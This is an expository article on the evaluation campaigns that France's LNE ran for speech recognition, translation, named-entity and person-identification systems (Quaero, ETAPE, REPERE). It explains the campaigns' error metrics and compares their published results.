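# LNE's evaluation campaigns for speech, language and multimedia technology

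## Background: the NIST model, the French ESTER campaigns and LNE's role

The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) is France's national laboratory for measurement science and product testing. Since 2008 it has also evaluated software that handles speech, text and images, such as programs that transcribe a broadcast, tell its speakers apart, translate it or find the names in it. Much of this work was done through evaluation campaigns, in which several teams run their systems on the same unseen data and one body scores all the outputs by the same rules. LNE did the scoring in Quaero, a large Franco-German research programme, in ETAPE, which used French radio and television, and in REPERE, where systems had to recognise people on television. The procedure came from the United States, and French researchers had applied it to radio news before LNE took over the scoring.

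### How a metrology laboratory came to score language technology

LNE opened in 1901 as a test laboratory for industry, inside the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers in Paris. As de Mercey and Pillet recount in *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)* (2025), a law of January 1978 made it a public industrial and commercial body under the ministry for industry, with the right to sell services. In 2005 it took charge of the national network of metrology laboratories. State grants pay for most of its public-service work, but in 2024 it earned nearly 80% of its income itself, mostly from calibration, tests, certification and training. Its largest contract was to check breathalysers for the Interior Ministry.

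Guillaume Avrin, then head of AI evaluation at LNE, told the magazine ActuIA that LNE's work on language technology began in 2008 on guidance from the public authorities, in connection with questions of sovereignty that he did not specify. The Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the French defence procurement agency, had a team of about five specialists and bought research on speech, translation and scanned documents. *National plans and international connections and synergies* (Geoffrois, 2012), a set of slides by a DGA official, lists the components of these projects, with the note "first organized internally, now by LNE" beside evaluation.

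Edouard Geoffrois argued in *An Economic View on Human Language Technology Evaluation* (2008) that evaluation campaigns are needed because the systems learn to reproduce a human ability. A person has to write the correct transcript of a radio programme, for example, which costs money, and the transcript can't be used to test a system that has trained on it. A good test set therefore helps every laboratory in the field, and the one that pays for it benefits hardly more than the others. Geoffrois concluded that campaigns fit for research need public funding, and by 2012 his list of lessons included a dedicated public structure for evaluation.

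In *Evaluating artificial intelligence*, a statement of May 2018, LNE argued that a campaign needs a trusted third party competent in metrology. It cited its neutrality, which its statutes require, and its experience with protocols that make measurements repeatable. Juliette Kahn of LNE said in *Les technologies pour les langues régionales de France*, the proceedings of a 2015 colloquium from the Délégation générale à la langue française et aux langues de France, that metrology deals mainly with physical quantities, but that information technology increasingly needs measurement standards and common references too.

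These accounts come from the buyer and the supplier, and none explains why the work did not go to ELDA, the agency that already produced and distributed language data and had helped to organise tests. Separation of roles is a plausible reason, because the DGA paid for research and ELDA made the corpora, while LNE did neither.

### The method of NIST and DARPA

The evaluation model came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American metrology institute, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. From the 1980s, DARPA paid laboratories to work on speech recognition and NIST tested the systems they built. The American evaluations most similar to the French campaigns were the Rich Transcription series, which ran from 2002 to 2009. A rich transcription adds other information to the words spoken. According to NIST, the tasks over the years included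 identifying who spoke when, where sentences ended and where speakers stumbled, to make transcripts easier for people to read and more useful for machine processing.

A campaign of this kind begins with a published plan. NIST's *The 2009 (RT-09) Rich Transcription Meeting Recognition Evaluation Plan* (2009) fixed the tasks, the file formats, the error measures and the commands for running the scoring software. Teams could train on any publicly available data, and NIST had worked with the community to assemble a suitable set. The teams then received 180 minutes of new test recordings from ten meetings, without the human transcripts.

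Each team processing this material had to name one primary system per task, so that it could not submit several variants and count only the best result. All processing had to be automatic, and teams could not adjust their settings based on the test data. NIST compared the outputs with the human reference using a toolkit that anyone could download. Because spelling could affect scores, NIST also specified which spellings to use, following the *American Heritage Dictionary* first and then the most common form on the web. Each team wrote a description of its system, and after scoring, the teams explained their methods at a closing workshop.

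DARPA also used the scores as a management tool. NIST's autumn 2004 plan mentions accuracy targets for the contractors of EARS, DARPA's speech transcription programme. The targets applied to systems whose processing time was at most ten times the length of the recording for broadcast news, and twenty times for telephone conversations. Geoffrois listed the same uses for France: steering research, judging proposals and managing projects.

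### ESTER: the method on French radio

One earlier campaign had covered broadcast news in French. It was part of a set of joint research actions that AUPELF, an association of French-speaking universities, ran from 1996 to 1999, and it had no immediate successor. *Technolangue* (2004) describes a general problem in which the authorities regularly supported language technology, but through projects of limited length whose results nobody kept in use afterwards. The ministries of research, culture and industry launched the Technolangue programme in 2002 to create something permanent.

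ESTER, whose name abbreviates the French for "evaluation of systems for the rich transcription of radio broadcasts", was the programme's campaign for speech. The research ministry funded it, and the Association francophone de la communication parlée (AFCP), a learned society for speech research, led it with the support of the DGA and ELDA. LNE had no part in it. Jeanmaire (2003), in *ELRA news*, invited public and private research centres to take part. The training, development and test data were free to any team that returned results, and teams that completed the obligatory tasks could keep the data.

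The campaign initially offered 25 hours of transcribed news from France Inter and 15 from Radio France Internationale, along with newspaper text from *Le Monde* and debates of the European Parliament. By the end, the corpus had grown to 100 hours of annotated recordings, with speaker identities, acoustic conditions and named entities, and another 1,677 hours without transcripts (Galliano et al., 2006). A named entity is a mention of a person, place, organisation, date, amount or similar item that a system must find and classify.

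The campaign ran from 2003 to January 2005, and its tasks fell into three groups, which, as Gravier et al. (2004) explain, the organisers scored separately:

- Transcription, in one version with a limit on computing time and one without.
- Segmentation, which meant finding speech and music, following one given speaker through a recording, and dividing the recording among all its speakers.
- Information extraction, in practice the detection of named entities in eight classes, from either a human or an automatic transcript.

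The named-entity task was a trial meant to test the protocol, not measure performance, according to the *ESTER Evaluation Package*, the set of data, tools and results that ELDA distributes. *The ESTER phase II evaluation campaign* (Galliano, Geoffrois and colleagues, 2005) also calls the task preliminary.

LIUM, the computing laboratory of the university at Le Mans, took part with a system built on Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University. *The LIUM speech transcription system* (Deléglise, Estève et al., 2005) reports a word error rate of 28.2% with few changes to the decoder. The laboratory's official result in the campaign was 23.6%, so its system still got almost one word in four wrong on radio news, which is relatively easy material because presenters mostly read from a script.

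A second campaign, ESTER 2, added accented French from African stations and ended in 2009. When LNE and ELDA prepared the REPERE corpus, they kept the ESTER 2 guidelines for annotating speech, as Kahn, Galibert and colleagues report in *The REPERE Challenge*.

### Three error rates

Three measures recur in nearly all these campaigns. Each compares a *reference*, the human annotation that the organisers take as correct, with a *hypothesis*, the system's output. Lower scores are better, and all three can exceed 100% because a system can output things that are not in the reference.

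**Word error rate (WER)** serves for transcription. The scoring program lines up the two texts so as to find the smallest number of errors, then counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I) and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the reference is "the minister will answer questions from the press tomorrow morning", which has ten words, and the system writes "the ministers will answer all questions from press tomorrow morning". The system has substituted one word, inserted one and deleted one, so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. All errors count equally, whether or not they change the meaning. This is awkward in French, where *ministre* and *ministres* sound identical. NIST required homophones to be spelled correctly for the context, whereas Kahn and colleagues handled them case by case.

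NIST and REPERE also treated overlapping speech differently. NIST's main score in 2009 included passages with up to four simultaneous speakers, while REPERE's transcription score excluded overlapping passages. WERs from the two campaigns therefore measure different things.

**Diarization error rate (DER)** serves for speaker diarization, which divides a recording by who speaks when, using abstract labels instead of names. The measure adds up three kinds of wrong time and divides by the total speech time in the reference:

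DER = (missed speech + false alarms + speaker confusion) / total reference speech time

System labels such as "speaker 1" don't identify a particular person, so the scoring program pairs them with reference speakers before it counts confusion. Each speaker can be paired with at most one label, and vice versa. The program uses the pairing that gives the system the best result.

In an example recording, Anne speaks for 60 seconds and Bruno for 40. The system assigns 50 seconds of Anne's speech to label A and the other 10 to label C. It assigns 35 seconds of Bruno's speech to label B and misses the other 5. It also marks 3 seconds of music as speech. The best pairing is Anne with A and Bruno with B. Label C contains only Anne's voice, but she is already paired with A, so those 10 seconds count as confusion. The DER is (5 + 3 + 10) / 100, or 18%. Splitting one speaker across two labels therefore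 counts as an error, which is right for users who want to find everything Anne said.

Both NIST and LNE allowed a tolerance of 250 milliseconds on each side of a speaker boundary in the reference. If the annotator marks a change of speaker at 12.00 seconds, the scoring program ignores the audio between 11.75 and 12.25. A system that puts the change at 12.20 loses nothing, and one that puts it at 12.40 loses only the last 0.15 seconds. The *RT-04S Transcription Evaluation Plan* (2004) introduced such a margin to allow for timing errors in the reference. The 2009 plan adds that it is debatable when speech begins in a word that starts with a stop consonant such as *p* or *t*. However, the margins at the start and end of a half-second interjection cover it completely, so the score leaves out some of the quick exchanges where diarization is hardest.

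**Slot error rate (SER)** serves for named entities and similar items, or "slots". A missed item (D) or an invented one (I) costs 1 point. An item that the system finds but classifies wrongly (T), or whose boundaries it misplaces (F), costs half a point. With R items in the reference:

SER = (D + I + 0.5 × (T + F)) / R

If a text contains ten entities and the system misses one, adds a false one, misclassifies two and cuts one short, the SER is (1 + 1 + 0.5 × 3) / 10, or 35%. An entity with both the wrong type and the wrong boundaries counts as a full error. In REPERE, where systems had to find spoken names, Kahn and colleagues counted a wrong identity as a type error and a boundary more than 250 milliseconds off as a boundary error.

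The choice of half-point weights affects how a team should tune its system. A misclassified entity counts as a smaller error than a missed one, so guessing can reduce the error rate. Even a system that is certain to get the type wrong but the boundaries right lowers its expected error by answering when the chance that an entity is there exceeds two in three.

All three measures depend on a reference written beforehand. According to Kahn's 2015 talk, this lets anyone repeat the test later and gives developers a fixed target. The method suits translation less well, because a sentence has many good translations and nobody can list them all in advance. For translation, the organisers may instead ask people to judge the outputs afterwards, but they must do so again for each new output. NIST's TRECVID evaluations of video search relied on such judgements.

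### LNE and NIST compared

The two institutes used nearly the same measures, but they worked under different conditions.

| | NIST | LNE |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Federal agency within the US Department of Commerce | Public industrial and commercial body under the ministry for industry |
| Who pays | NIST sponsored the Rich Transcription series; DARPA paid the EARS contractors | In REPERE the DGA bought the corpus and the evaluation, and the research agency ANR gave grants to the teams; the innovation agency OSEO funded Quaero |
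| Who makes the data | In 2009, the European AMI project and NIST recorded the meetings | Usually ELDA |
| Who scores | NIST, with a public toolkit | LNE |
| Languages | English in every Rich Transcription round, with others in 2003 and 2004; translation mostly from Arabic and Chinese into English | Mostly French, with Arabic and English in some campaigns for the DGA |
| Continuity | Nine rounds between 2002 and 2009 | As long as each project lasted: yearly in Quaero from 2008 to 2013, and from 2012 to 2014 in REPERE |

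The separation was not complete on either side. NIST used alignment tools from LIMSI to fix the speech boundaries in its 2009 reference. LIMSI, a French laboratory, built speech recognition systems and had competed in ESTER.

Changes in test data make it hard to track progress across a series of evaluations. NIST moved from broadcast news and telephone calls to meetings, and its 2009 round had an entirely new test set. LNE had the same difficulty. Physical metrology relies on stable standards, such as a reference mass, whereas a test corpus loses its value once developers have studied it. Replacing the corpus changes the scale, because a harder one raises the error rate of an unchanged system. Kahn concluded that scores on two different corpora cannot show progress, even with the same measure, and that the systems must be rerun on the same data.

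A difference between two scores may not be statistically significant. NIST's toolkit includes a program that compares two systems' errors segment by segment and applies standard significance tests. Kahn named the estimation of significance as one of the tasks of a good measure but admitted that it is not easy. Her example was BLEU, a translation score that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, where specialists struggle to tell whether 40 and 45 really differ. Speech evaluation has a similar problem. The three-hour test set of REPERE's trial run contained 33,247 transcribed words, but they came from a handful of programmes. One difficult speaker can cause errors in hundreds of words, so the evidence is weaker than the word count suggests.

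The NIST and REPERE rules differ most sharply on publication. Under the 2009 American plan, a team that submitted its output had to let NIST publish its scores under the team's name and let other research sites use the output for experiments. In REPERE, a team could publish its own results but needed permission to name other participants or cite their results. Kahn and colleagues followed this rule in their paper, which names none of the three consortia that took part in the trial run.

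Anonymity makes it easier to enter a campaign. A company does not have to worry that a rival will use its bad score in sales material, and a laboratory can test a risky idea without failing publicly. This matters in a small national field, where participants learn little from a campaign with two entrants and the same agencies decide on the next grants.

When results are anonymous, outside readers can see the spread of scores but cannot connect the best one with the method behind it. A team that did badly can choose not to identify itself, so the results published under a name will tend to be the good ones. In 2015, a year after the last REPERE campaign, Kahn reported that "consortium 1" had made particular progress, but her listeners could not look up what it had done. They could still get the corpora and the submitted outputs from ELDA, so a newcomer could compare a system with those already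 evaluated without knowing who had built them.

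## 2008 to 2013: speech, translation and named entities in Quaero and ETAPE

LNE's first language campaigns were part of Quaero (Latin for "I seek"), a programme to make text, speech, music, images and video searchable. The idea dated from 2004, before YouTube and Twitter existed, as Lamel noted in *Speech Processing Technologies in Quaero* (2012). The programme ran from 2008 to 2013. OSEO, the French innovation agency, provided the public money, and the European Commission authorised €99 million of state aid in March 2008.

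By 2012 Quaero had 27 partners. Companies led the application projects. Exalead, for example, built a search engine for news video, and Yacast built a media-monitoring service that measured how long politicians spoke on air. The laboratories shared a research project on the underlying technologies, and another project produced the data. *Speech Recognition for Machine Translation in Quaero*, by Lamel, Courcinous and colleagues, describes yearly evaluations of more than 30 technologies. ESTER had been open to any team that returned results, but Quaero tested its own partners, so each of its speech and translation rankings covers only three or four teams.

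### Speech recognition in nine languages

The speech recognition teams were the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), RWTH Aachen University, and LIMSI together with Vocapia Research, a company in Orsay. LNE organised the tests and distributed the evaluation plan and scoring tools, while the DGA coordinated. The partners began with English, French and German and added two languages a year. By 2011 the test had grown to 30 hours of recordings in nine languages. Lamel and colleagues count 47 submissions that year, while Lamel, writing alone, counts 91, perhaps because the higher figure includes variants of the same system.

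The recordings mixed broadcast news with "broadcast conversation", the organisers' term for talk shows, debates and podcasts. The table gives case-insensitive word error rates (WER). Its last two columns compare the LIMSI and Vocapia systems of two successive years on the same development recordings.

| Language | First tested | 2010 test (%) | 2011 test (%) | 2011 system, same data (%) | 2012 system, same data (%) |
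|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2008 | 17.3 | 19.8 | – | – |
| French | 2008 | 19.0 | 14.9 | – | – |
| German | 2008 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| Russian | 2009 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| Spanish | 2009 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 16.1 | 15.2 |
| Greek | 2010 | 20.7 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Polish | 2010 | 20.0 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| Italian | 2011 | – | 18.0 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Portuguese | 2011 | – | 22.7 | 23.7 | 17.4 |

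The English WER rose between 2010 and 2011, but the recordings were different. Lamel and colleagues warn that the 2011 data contained much more conversation, and their summary says its share in French rose from 50% to 70%. However, they also list the 2010 French recordings as 53 minutes of news and 2 hours 7 minutes of conversation, which is already 70% conversation. If those durations are right, the French mix hardly changed, and either the systems had improved or the new programmes were easier.

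The last two columns allow a better comparison. Error rates for Italian and Portuguese, the newest languages, fell by about a quarter in a year, while the rate for Greek didn't fall. This fits Lamel's observation that error rates fall quickly on a new problem and by about 6% a year on an old one. The comparison probably favours the 2012 systems a little, since teams use development recordings to adjust their settings.

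Much of a system's accuracy came from adapting to individual voices. RWTH's French recogniser had a WER of 32.2% on the 2010 development data before any adaptation. Correcting for differences in the length of speakers' vocal tracts reduced this to 25.5%, and a further adjustment to each speaker reduced it to 23.2%. Three later refinements together removed only 0.9 points. RWTH then combined several versions of its recogniser and reached 20.9%.

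The Quaero partners used the same method to combine different teams' transcripts for the translation test. ROVER, a NIST program, aligns several transcripts word by word and chooses between them. For German it took the most common word, and for French the word with the highest confidence score. The combined transcripts had a WER of 18.1% in German and 20.8% in French on the 2010 test data, this time counting wrong capitals as errors. Capitals matter for translation from German because German capitalizes every noun.

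In German, the combination improved only capitalization. Its WER was 18.1% when capitals were counted, against 21.2% for the best single system, and 17.0% against 16.9% when they weren't. In French, the WER with capitals fell from 21.9% to 20.8%, a relative gain of about 5%. Lamel and colleagues give the gain as 17.4%, which doesn't follow from their own figures. They also report a WER without capitals of 19.0% for LIMSI and Vocapia alone and 19.6% for the combination, so it is unclear whether voting helped in French.

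Some of the remaining errors would be hard for people to avoid too. Lamel describes an experiment in which 40 native speakers of French and 76 of English had to identify the middle word in extracts of three to nine words. In 90% of the extracts, a recogniser had got that word wrong. Typical cases were *et* ("and") and *est* ("is"), which can sound alike in French. The listeners' error rate was 21.5% in French and 22.5% in English. It dropped sharply with more context, especially when the extract grew from three words to five. A recogniser may make such mistakes even when it processes the sounds well enough, because it lacks the information needed to choose between two readings.

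Quaero also tested speaker diarization. In the cross-show version, systems had to give a speaker the same label in every programme of a collection. Lamel reports that the diarization error rate (DER) was much higher than when each programme was treated separately, rising from 11.6% to 22.5% in English, from 16.4% to 26.7% in French and from 18.3% to 26.1% in German. Most of the increase came from confusing one speaker with another, not from missing speech.

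The obvious way to group the voices in a whole collection is to join all the recordings and process them in one pass, but this takes a lot of computing. Grouping the voices within each broadcast first and then comparing the groups takes less. Both methods require the complete collection at the start, but a broadcaster's archive grows every day, so researchers in the programme also tried an incremental method that compares each new broadcast only with the speakers from earlier ones.

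### Translating speech between French and German

LNE ran the speech tests and the DGA ran the translation tests, according to Lamel and colleagues. *Advances on Spoken Language Translation in the Quaero Program*, which Boudahmane of the DGA wrote with Buschbeck and colleagues, confirms that the DGA designed and conducted the 2011 translation campaign.

Of the four teams, KIT, LIMSI and RWTH entered statistical systems, which learn from large collections of translated text. SYSTRAN, a translation software company, entered its commercial engine, which relied mainly on dictionaries and hand-written rules. The test texts, about 23,000 words of German and 21,000 of French, came from the previous year's speech recognition test. Each system translated a human transcript, to test translation alone, and the combined automatic transcript, to test the whole process from speech to translated text.

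The translators who prepared the references had to re-divide the human transcripts into sentences, because speech recognition data usually comes in time-based segments that can end where a speaker takes a breath. Such segments had caused problems in the previous evaluation. Two professionals then translated each text independently, so that a system's output could match either version.

The DGA used two automatic measures. One was BLEU, based on shared word sequences, where higher scores are better. The other, translation edit rate (TER), counts the changes needed to turn the output into one of the references, and lower is better. An edit may insert, delete or replace a word, or move a whole group of words. The BLEU scores were as follows:

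| Team | German to French, human transcript | German to French, automatic | French to German, human transcript | French to German, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIT | 29.6 | 18.4 | 20.6 | 18.9 |
| LIMSI | 25.9 | 13.4 | 26.8 | 17.0 |
| RWTH | 25.2 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 17.6 |
| SYSTRAN | 20.4 | 10.0 | 18.2 | 16.0 |

From German to French, every system lost between 9 and 13 points when it worked from the automatic transcript. From French to German, LIMSI lost 9.8 points but the others lost at most 2.2. The number of misrecognised words can't explain this pattern, because the French transcript had the higher WER. Segmentation may have played a part, since the human transcripts came in proper sentences while a program had divided the automatic ones. German often puts the verb at the end of a clause, so a break in the wrong place could separate the verb from its subject. The campaign didn't test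 the effects of recognition errors and segmentation separately.

SYSTRAN came last in all four conditions on both BLEU and TER. Boudahmane and colleagues note that developers tune statistical systems to score well on such measures, and that people often prefer the output of rule-based systems. The campaign published no human judgements, so its results don't show which translations readers would have found more useful.

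The DGA also scored KIT's and RWTH's 2009 and 2010 systems on the 2011 French-to-German test with automatic transcripts, so each team's systems could be compared on the same data. KIT's BLEU score rose from 16.4 to 17.7 and then 18.9. Its TER improved from 67.5% to 66.1% but then worsened to 68.0%, the worst of the three. RWTH improved on both measures every year.

### Named entities inside named entities

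Quaero's work on named entities began with a baseline evaluation in 2009. Galibert, Quintard and colleagues described it in *Named and Specific Entity Detection in Varied Data* (2010). Four partners entered 16 systems across four tasks:

- finding traditional entities, such as people and places, in French broadcast news, as a repeat of the ESTER 2 test;
- finding the same kinds of entity in old newspapers that a program had converted from scanned pages to text;
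- finding the names of genes and proteins in medical abstracts;
- finding references in patents.

In each task, a system had to mark a stretch of text and classify it, so the slot error rate (SER) could measure performance on all of them.

The next step was a more detailed definition of an entity, which Grouin, Rosset and colleagues set out in *Proposal for an Extension of Traditional Named Entities* (2011). It has seven main types: people, functions, organisations, places, products, amounts and times. A *type* states what the whole phrase refers to, and *components* state what the words inside it contribute. One entity can also contain another. For example, the French phrase *le maire de Paris Bertrand Delanoë* ("the mayor of Paris Bertrand Delanoë") has this structure:

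- **Function:** *maire de Paris*
  - Kind: *maire*
  - **Town:** *Paris*
    - Name: *Paris*
- **Person:** *Bertrand Delanoë*
  - First name: *Bertrand*
  - Last name: *Delanoë*

The bold labels are types and the others are components. A simpler scheme might record only a person and a town. The nested version also shows that the phrase names a public office and that the office belongs to Paris. This extra detail would help a program collect facts about people from broadcasts.

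This structure is difficult to score on automatic transcripts because annotators mark the entities on a correct transcript, while the extraction system works on the recogniser's output. For example, the recogniser might write *mère de Paris Bertrand de la Noé*, replacing *maire* (mayor) with *mère* (mother) and splitting the surname *Delanoë* into three words. If the system labels *de la Noé* as a last name, the scoring program has to match this to *Delanoë* in the reference.

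Galibert, Rosset and colleagues, from LNE and LIMSI, described a solution in *Structured and Extended Named Entity Evaluation in Automatic Speech Transcriptions* (2011). Their method transfers the reference annotation to the automatic transcript before scoring. The program aligns the two texts, looks for the words in the automatic transcript that correspond to each annotated phrase, and places the reference labels on those words. In the example, "last name" moves from *Delanoë* to *de la Noé*. The reference and the system's output then refer to the same text, so the program can compare their labels and boundaries. Quaero used the method in its 2010 evaluation.

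The alignment has to be accurate, because a misplaced boundary can affect an entity and its neighbours. A correct label also doesn't guarantee a usable name, since someone searching the transcript for "Delanoë" would still not find him.

The nested scheme also exposed a fault in SER, which treats every label as a separate item of equal weight. In the example, the function has four labels, including those for the town inside it, and the person has three. A surname alone would have two, so a system would lose twice as much for missing *maire de Paris* as for missing *Delanoë*, only because the annotators divided the longer phrase into more parts.

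Ben Jannet, Adda-Decker and colleagues, a group that included Galibert and Kahn of LNE, proposed a remedy in *ETER* (2014). Their entity tree error rate scores whole entities and treats mistakes in their internal structure as part of the error for each one:

ETER = (I + D + sum of E) / N

Here I is the number of invented entities, D the number of missed ones and N the number in the reference. E is the error for an entity that the system has found but may have analysed wrongly. It combines two parts:

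E = (1 − α) × E_T + α × E_C

E_T measures errors in the entity's type and boundaries, E_C measures errors in its components, and α sets the weight of the components. If α is 0.5 and a system gets the type and boundaries right but half of the components wrong, the error is 0.25. Someone who only wants to know which people a programme mentions could choose a lower α than someone building a database of office-holders. The measure came too late for the ETAPE campaign, but Ben Jannet and colleagues used ETAPE results to compare it with SER.

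### ETAPE: debates and entertainment

ETAPE was an open campaign that adopted the nested entities from Quaero. *The ETAPE speech processing evaluation* (Galibert, Leixa and colleagues, 2014) presents it as the third campaign in the series that began with ESTER. The research agency ANR funded it, according to the entry *ETAPE Evaluation Package* (2017) in ISLRN, an international register of language data. The AFCP, the learned society that had led ESTER, also led ETAPE. The DGA and ELDA produced the data, and LNE supplied the scoring tools and the official results.

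ETAPE added television to ESTER's radio and concentrated on spontaneous speech. The teams received training data in 2011 and took the test in spring 2012, under six conditions:

- detecting passages in which several people speak at once;
- speaker diarization within each programme;
- speaker diarization across programmes;
- transcription;
- finding named entities in human transcripts;
- finding named entities in automatic transcripts.

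The corpus contained news and political debates from the channels BFM TV and LCP, entertainment from the regional channel TV8 Mont-Blanc, and talk programmes from the radio station France Inter. Gravier, Adda and colleagues give its size as 30 hours in the abstract of *The ETAPE corpus for the evaluation of speech-based TV content processing* (2012), but the durations in their table add up to 42 hours 10 minutes, with 25 hours 30 minutes for training and 8 hours 20 minutes each for development and testing. The table's total is more credible. The 30 hours may refer to television alone, which makes up 28 hours 40 minutes of the total.

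### Scoring people who talk at once

Earlier French evaluations had left overlapping speech out of the transcription score. This mattered little for news but a lot for debates, where interruptions are common. The usual WER calculation compares two sequences of words, but overlapping speech has no single correct sequence. If one guest says "no, I disagree" while another says "let me finish", a transcriber could reasonably put either sentence first or mix the two.

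NIST had met this problem in its evaluations of meetings, and for 2004 it built a prototype scoring tool that could align a system's output with up to three simultaneous speakers. Gravier and colleagues planned a simpler "bag of words" rule for ETAPE. A bag of words records which words occur and how often, but not their order. In the example, the two guests say six words between them. If a system outputs "no let me finish", all four of its words match and two are missing, so the error rate for the passage is 2/6, or 33%.

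Such a rule doesn't penalise a system for choosing one reasonable order over another. Its weakness is that "finish me let no" would get the same score. Gravier and colleagues wrote before the campaign ended, so their plan is evidence of what the organisers intended, not of the rule LNE finally applied.

In the detection task, systems only had to mark when an overlap began and ended, so word order did not matter. ELDA's annotators identified the overlaps by hand. The organisers then refined the boundaries by aligning the human transcript with an automatic one, so speech recognition errors could affect the reference. They treated the task as exploratory and used several measures.

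Galibert and colleagues published the official results without team names, but some participants released their own. LIMSI and the telecommunications company Orange reported an F1 score of up to 59.2% for overlap detection on the television part of the test. F1 combines the share of detected overlap that is real with the share of real overlap that the system detects. If the two shares were equal, the system would miss about 41% of the overlapping speech, and about 41% of what it marked would be false alarms.

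Overlaps made up 6.7% of the speech in these programmes, ranging from 1.2% in news to 10.4% in debates. Even imperfect detection helped diarization. Orange and LIMSI removed the detected overlaps before grouping the voices, so that mixed speech wouldn't distort the groups. They then assigned each overlap to the two speakers nearest to it in time, and this reduced their DER.

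## 2011 to 2014: recognising people on television in REPERE

ETAPE used television programmes but tested only what systems could extract from the soundtrack. REPERE, whose name abbreviates the French for "recognition of people in audiovisual programmes", also tested what they could extract from the picture. Systems had to identify who was speaking in a broadcast, who was visible, which names people said, and which names appeared on screen.

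The ANR and the DGA funded the project, and LNE and ELDA organised the campaigns. They held a trial campaign in January 2012 and official campaigns in early 2013 and 2014. *REPERE*, a project page from the Toulouse computing laboratory IRIT, describes a two-day workshop for all participants after each test. IRIT evaluated the detection of heads and on-screen text as a subcontractor for LNE.

The task required expertise in both speech and images, so laboratories from the two fields formed three consortia, each with 36 months of funding:

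- **SODA:** LIUM in Le Mans and the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland.
- **QCOMPERE:** LIMSI, Vocapia Research, Yacast and KIT, which had all taken part in Quaero, with the computing laboratories LIG in Grenoble and GREYC in Caen, and the Grenoble centre of INRIA, the national computing research institute.
- **PERCOL:** the computing laboratories LIF in Marseille and LIFL in Lille, the University of Avignon, and France Télécom, now Orange.

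### The programmes and their annotation

The recordings came from the news channel BFM TV and the parliamentary channel LCP. In 2013 they covered seven programmes: two news shows, three debates, a celebrity show, and parliamentary questions to the government. Galibert and Kahn report in *The first official REPERE evaluation* that the corpus then had 24 hours for training and 3 hours each for development and testing. It reached 60 hours by the end of the project.

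Annotators transcribed all the speech and identified the speakers, but they annotated only about one frame every ten seconds. They preferred frames with many faces, clearly visible faces or text (Poignant, Besacier and Quénot, *Nommage non supervisé des personnes dans les émissions de télévision*, 2014). The frames are therefore not a random sample of airtime.

On each frame, the annotators outlined every head above a minimum size, including heads seen from the side or from behind. They copied the on-screen text exactly and marked any names in it. They identified people who were well known or named in the programme, and gave everyone else a number. A shared database kept names consistent between the soundtrack and the picture.

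The consortia could answer the questions about speakers and visible people under three conditions:

- **Supervised:** they could use voice and face models of known people, built before the test.
- **Unsupervised:** they could not use such models, so they had to find the names elsewhere, mainly in what people said or in text on screen.
- **Single-modality:** they could use only voices to identify speakers, or only images to identify visible people, without transcripts or on-screen text.

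### Scoring lists of names

REPERE's main measure was the estimated global error rate (EGER). For each annotated frame, the scoring program compares the names in the reference with the names in the system's output. It pairs them one to one in the way that gives the fewest errors. A pair of different names is a confusion, an extra name from the system is a false alarm, and an unpaired name in the reference is a miss. The program adds up the errors over all frames:

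EGER = (confusions + false alarms + misses) / number of names in the reference

Suppose the reference for a frame contains A and B, and the system gives A, C and D. The program pairs A with A, which is correct, and B with C, which is a confusion. D is a false alarm. Under the 2013 rule, each error counts as one point, so the EGER for this frame is 2/2, or 100%, even though the system found A. The 2012 rule counted a confusion as only half a point, which gives 1.5/2, or 75%.

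LNE also changed how it scored anonymous people. In 2012 the main score included them, so a system gained credit for detecting an anonymous person without naming them. In 2013 LNE left them out of the main score and calculated a separate score that included them. The main scores for the two years are therefore not directly comparable.

Gay, Dupuy and colleagues (2014) point out in *Comparison of Two Methods for Unsupervised Person Identification in TV Shows* that EGER ignores where a face is on the screen. A system that swaps the names of two guests in the same frame still gets a perfect score for that frame.

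The 2013 rule also encouraged guessing, because it penalised a wrong name no more than a missing one. Favre, Damnati and colleagues explain in *PERCOLI* that this is why PERCOL tried to name every speaker and face it detected. A guess could worsen the score only when the annotators had not named the person, because any name then counted as a false alarm. Someone using the system to search an archive might prefer it to give fewer names and make fewer mistakes.

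### Results in 2012 and 2013

In the dry run, the global EGER for speakers and visible people ranged from 43.0% to 63.9% in the supervised condition. The best system had an error rate of 19.1% for speakers but 51.8% for visible people. Kahn and colleagues report an EGER of 55.6% to 83.4% for displayed names and a slot error rate of 55.3% to 83.6% for spoken names.

In their 2013 report, Galibert and Kahn call the consortia A, B and C. The table gives the consortia's main results as percentage error rates.

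| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers and visible people, supervised | 32.9 | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| Speakers, supervised | 22.8 | 17.6 | 17.7 |
| Visible people, supervised | 41.5 | 36.7 | 39.8 |
| Speakers and visible people, unsupervised | 39.5 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Speakers, unsupervised | 31.8 | 26.3 | 40.1 |
| Visible people, unsupervised | 46.1 | 46.4 | 47.8 |
| Speakers, voice only | 48.3 | 44.2 | 37.3 |
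| Visible people, image only | – | 62.2 | – |
| Diarization within each programme (DER) | 13.7 | 13.4 | 11.1 |
| Cross-show diarization (DER) | 33.1 | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Transcription (WER) | 28.0 | 16.4 | 15.2 |

The 2013 score that includes unnamed people is the closest match to the 2012 measure. It ranged from 37.5% to 43.0% in the supervised condition, so the worst system of 2013 equalled the best of the dry run, even though confusions were now penalised twice as heavily. This suggests that the systems improved, although the test recordings were different and the consortia had far more training data.

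Consortium B can be identified as QCOMPERE because Bredin, Poignant and colleagues, in *QCompere @ REPERE 2013*, report a transcription error rate of 16.43%, exactly B's official figure. They also report that combining all sources reduced the error rate for speakers from 44.2% with voice models alone to 17.8%, and the rate for visible people from 61.1% to 37.3%.

C had better voice models, diarization and transcription than B, but B identified speakers slightly better when both could use every source. Without voice models, C's error rate for speakers more than doubled. Good speech processing was therefore not enough, because the system also had to connect the right name to each voice.

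In cross-show diarization, requiring the same speaker label across programmes added only about 3 points to the error rate for B and C, compared with about 8 to 11 points in Quaero. Good cross-show diarization was useful for identification because a name found in one programme could then apply to the same voice in another.

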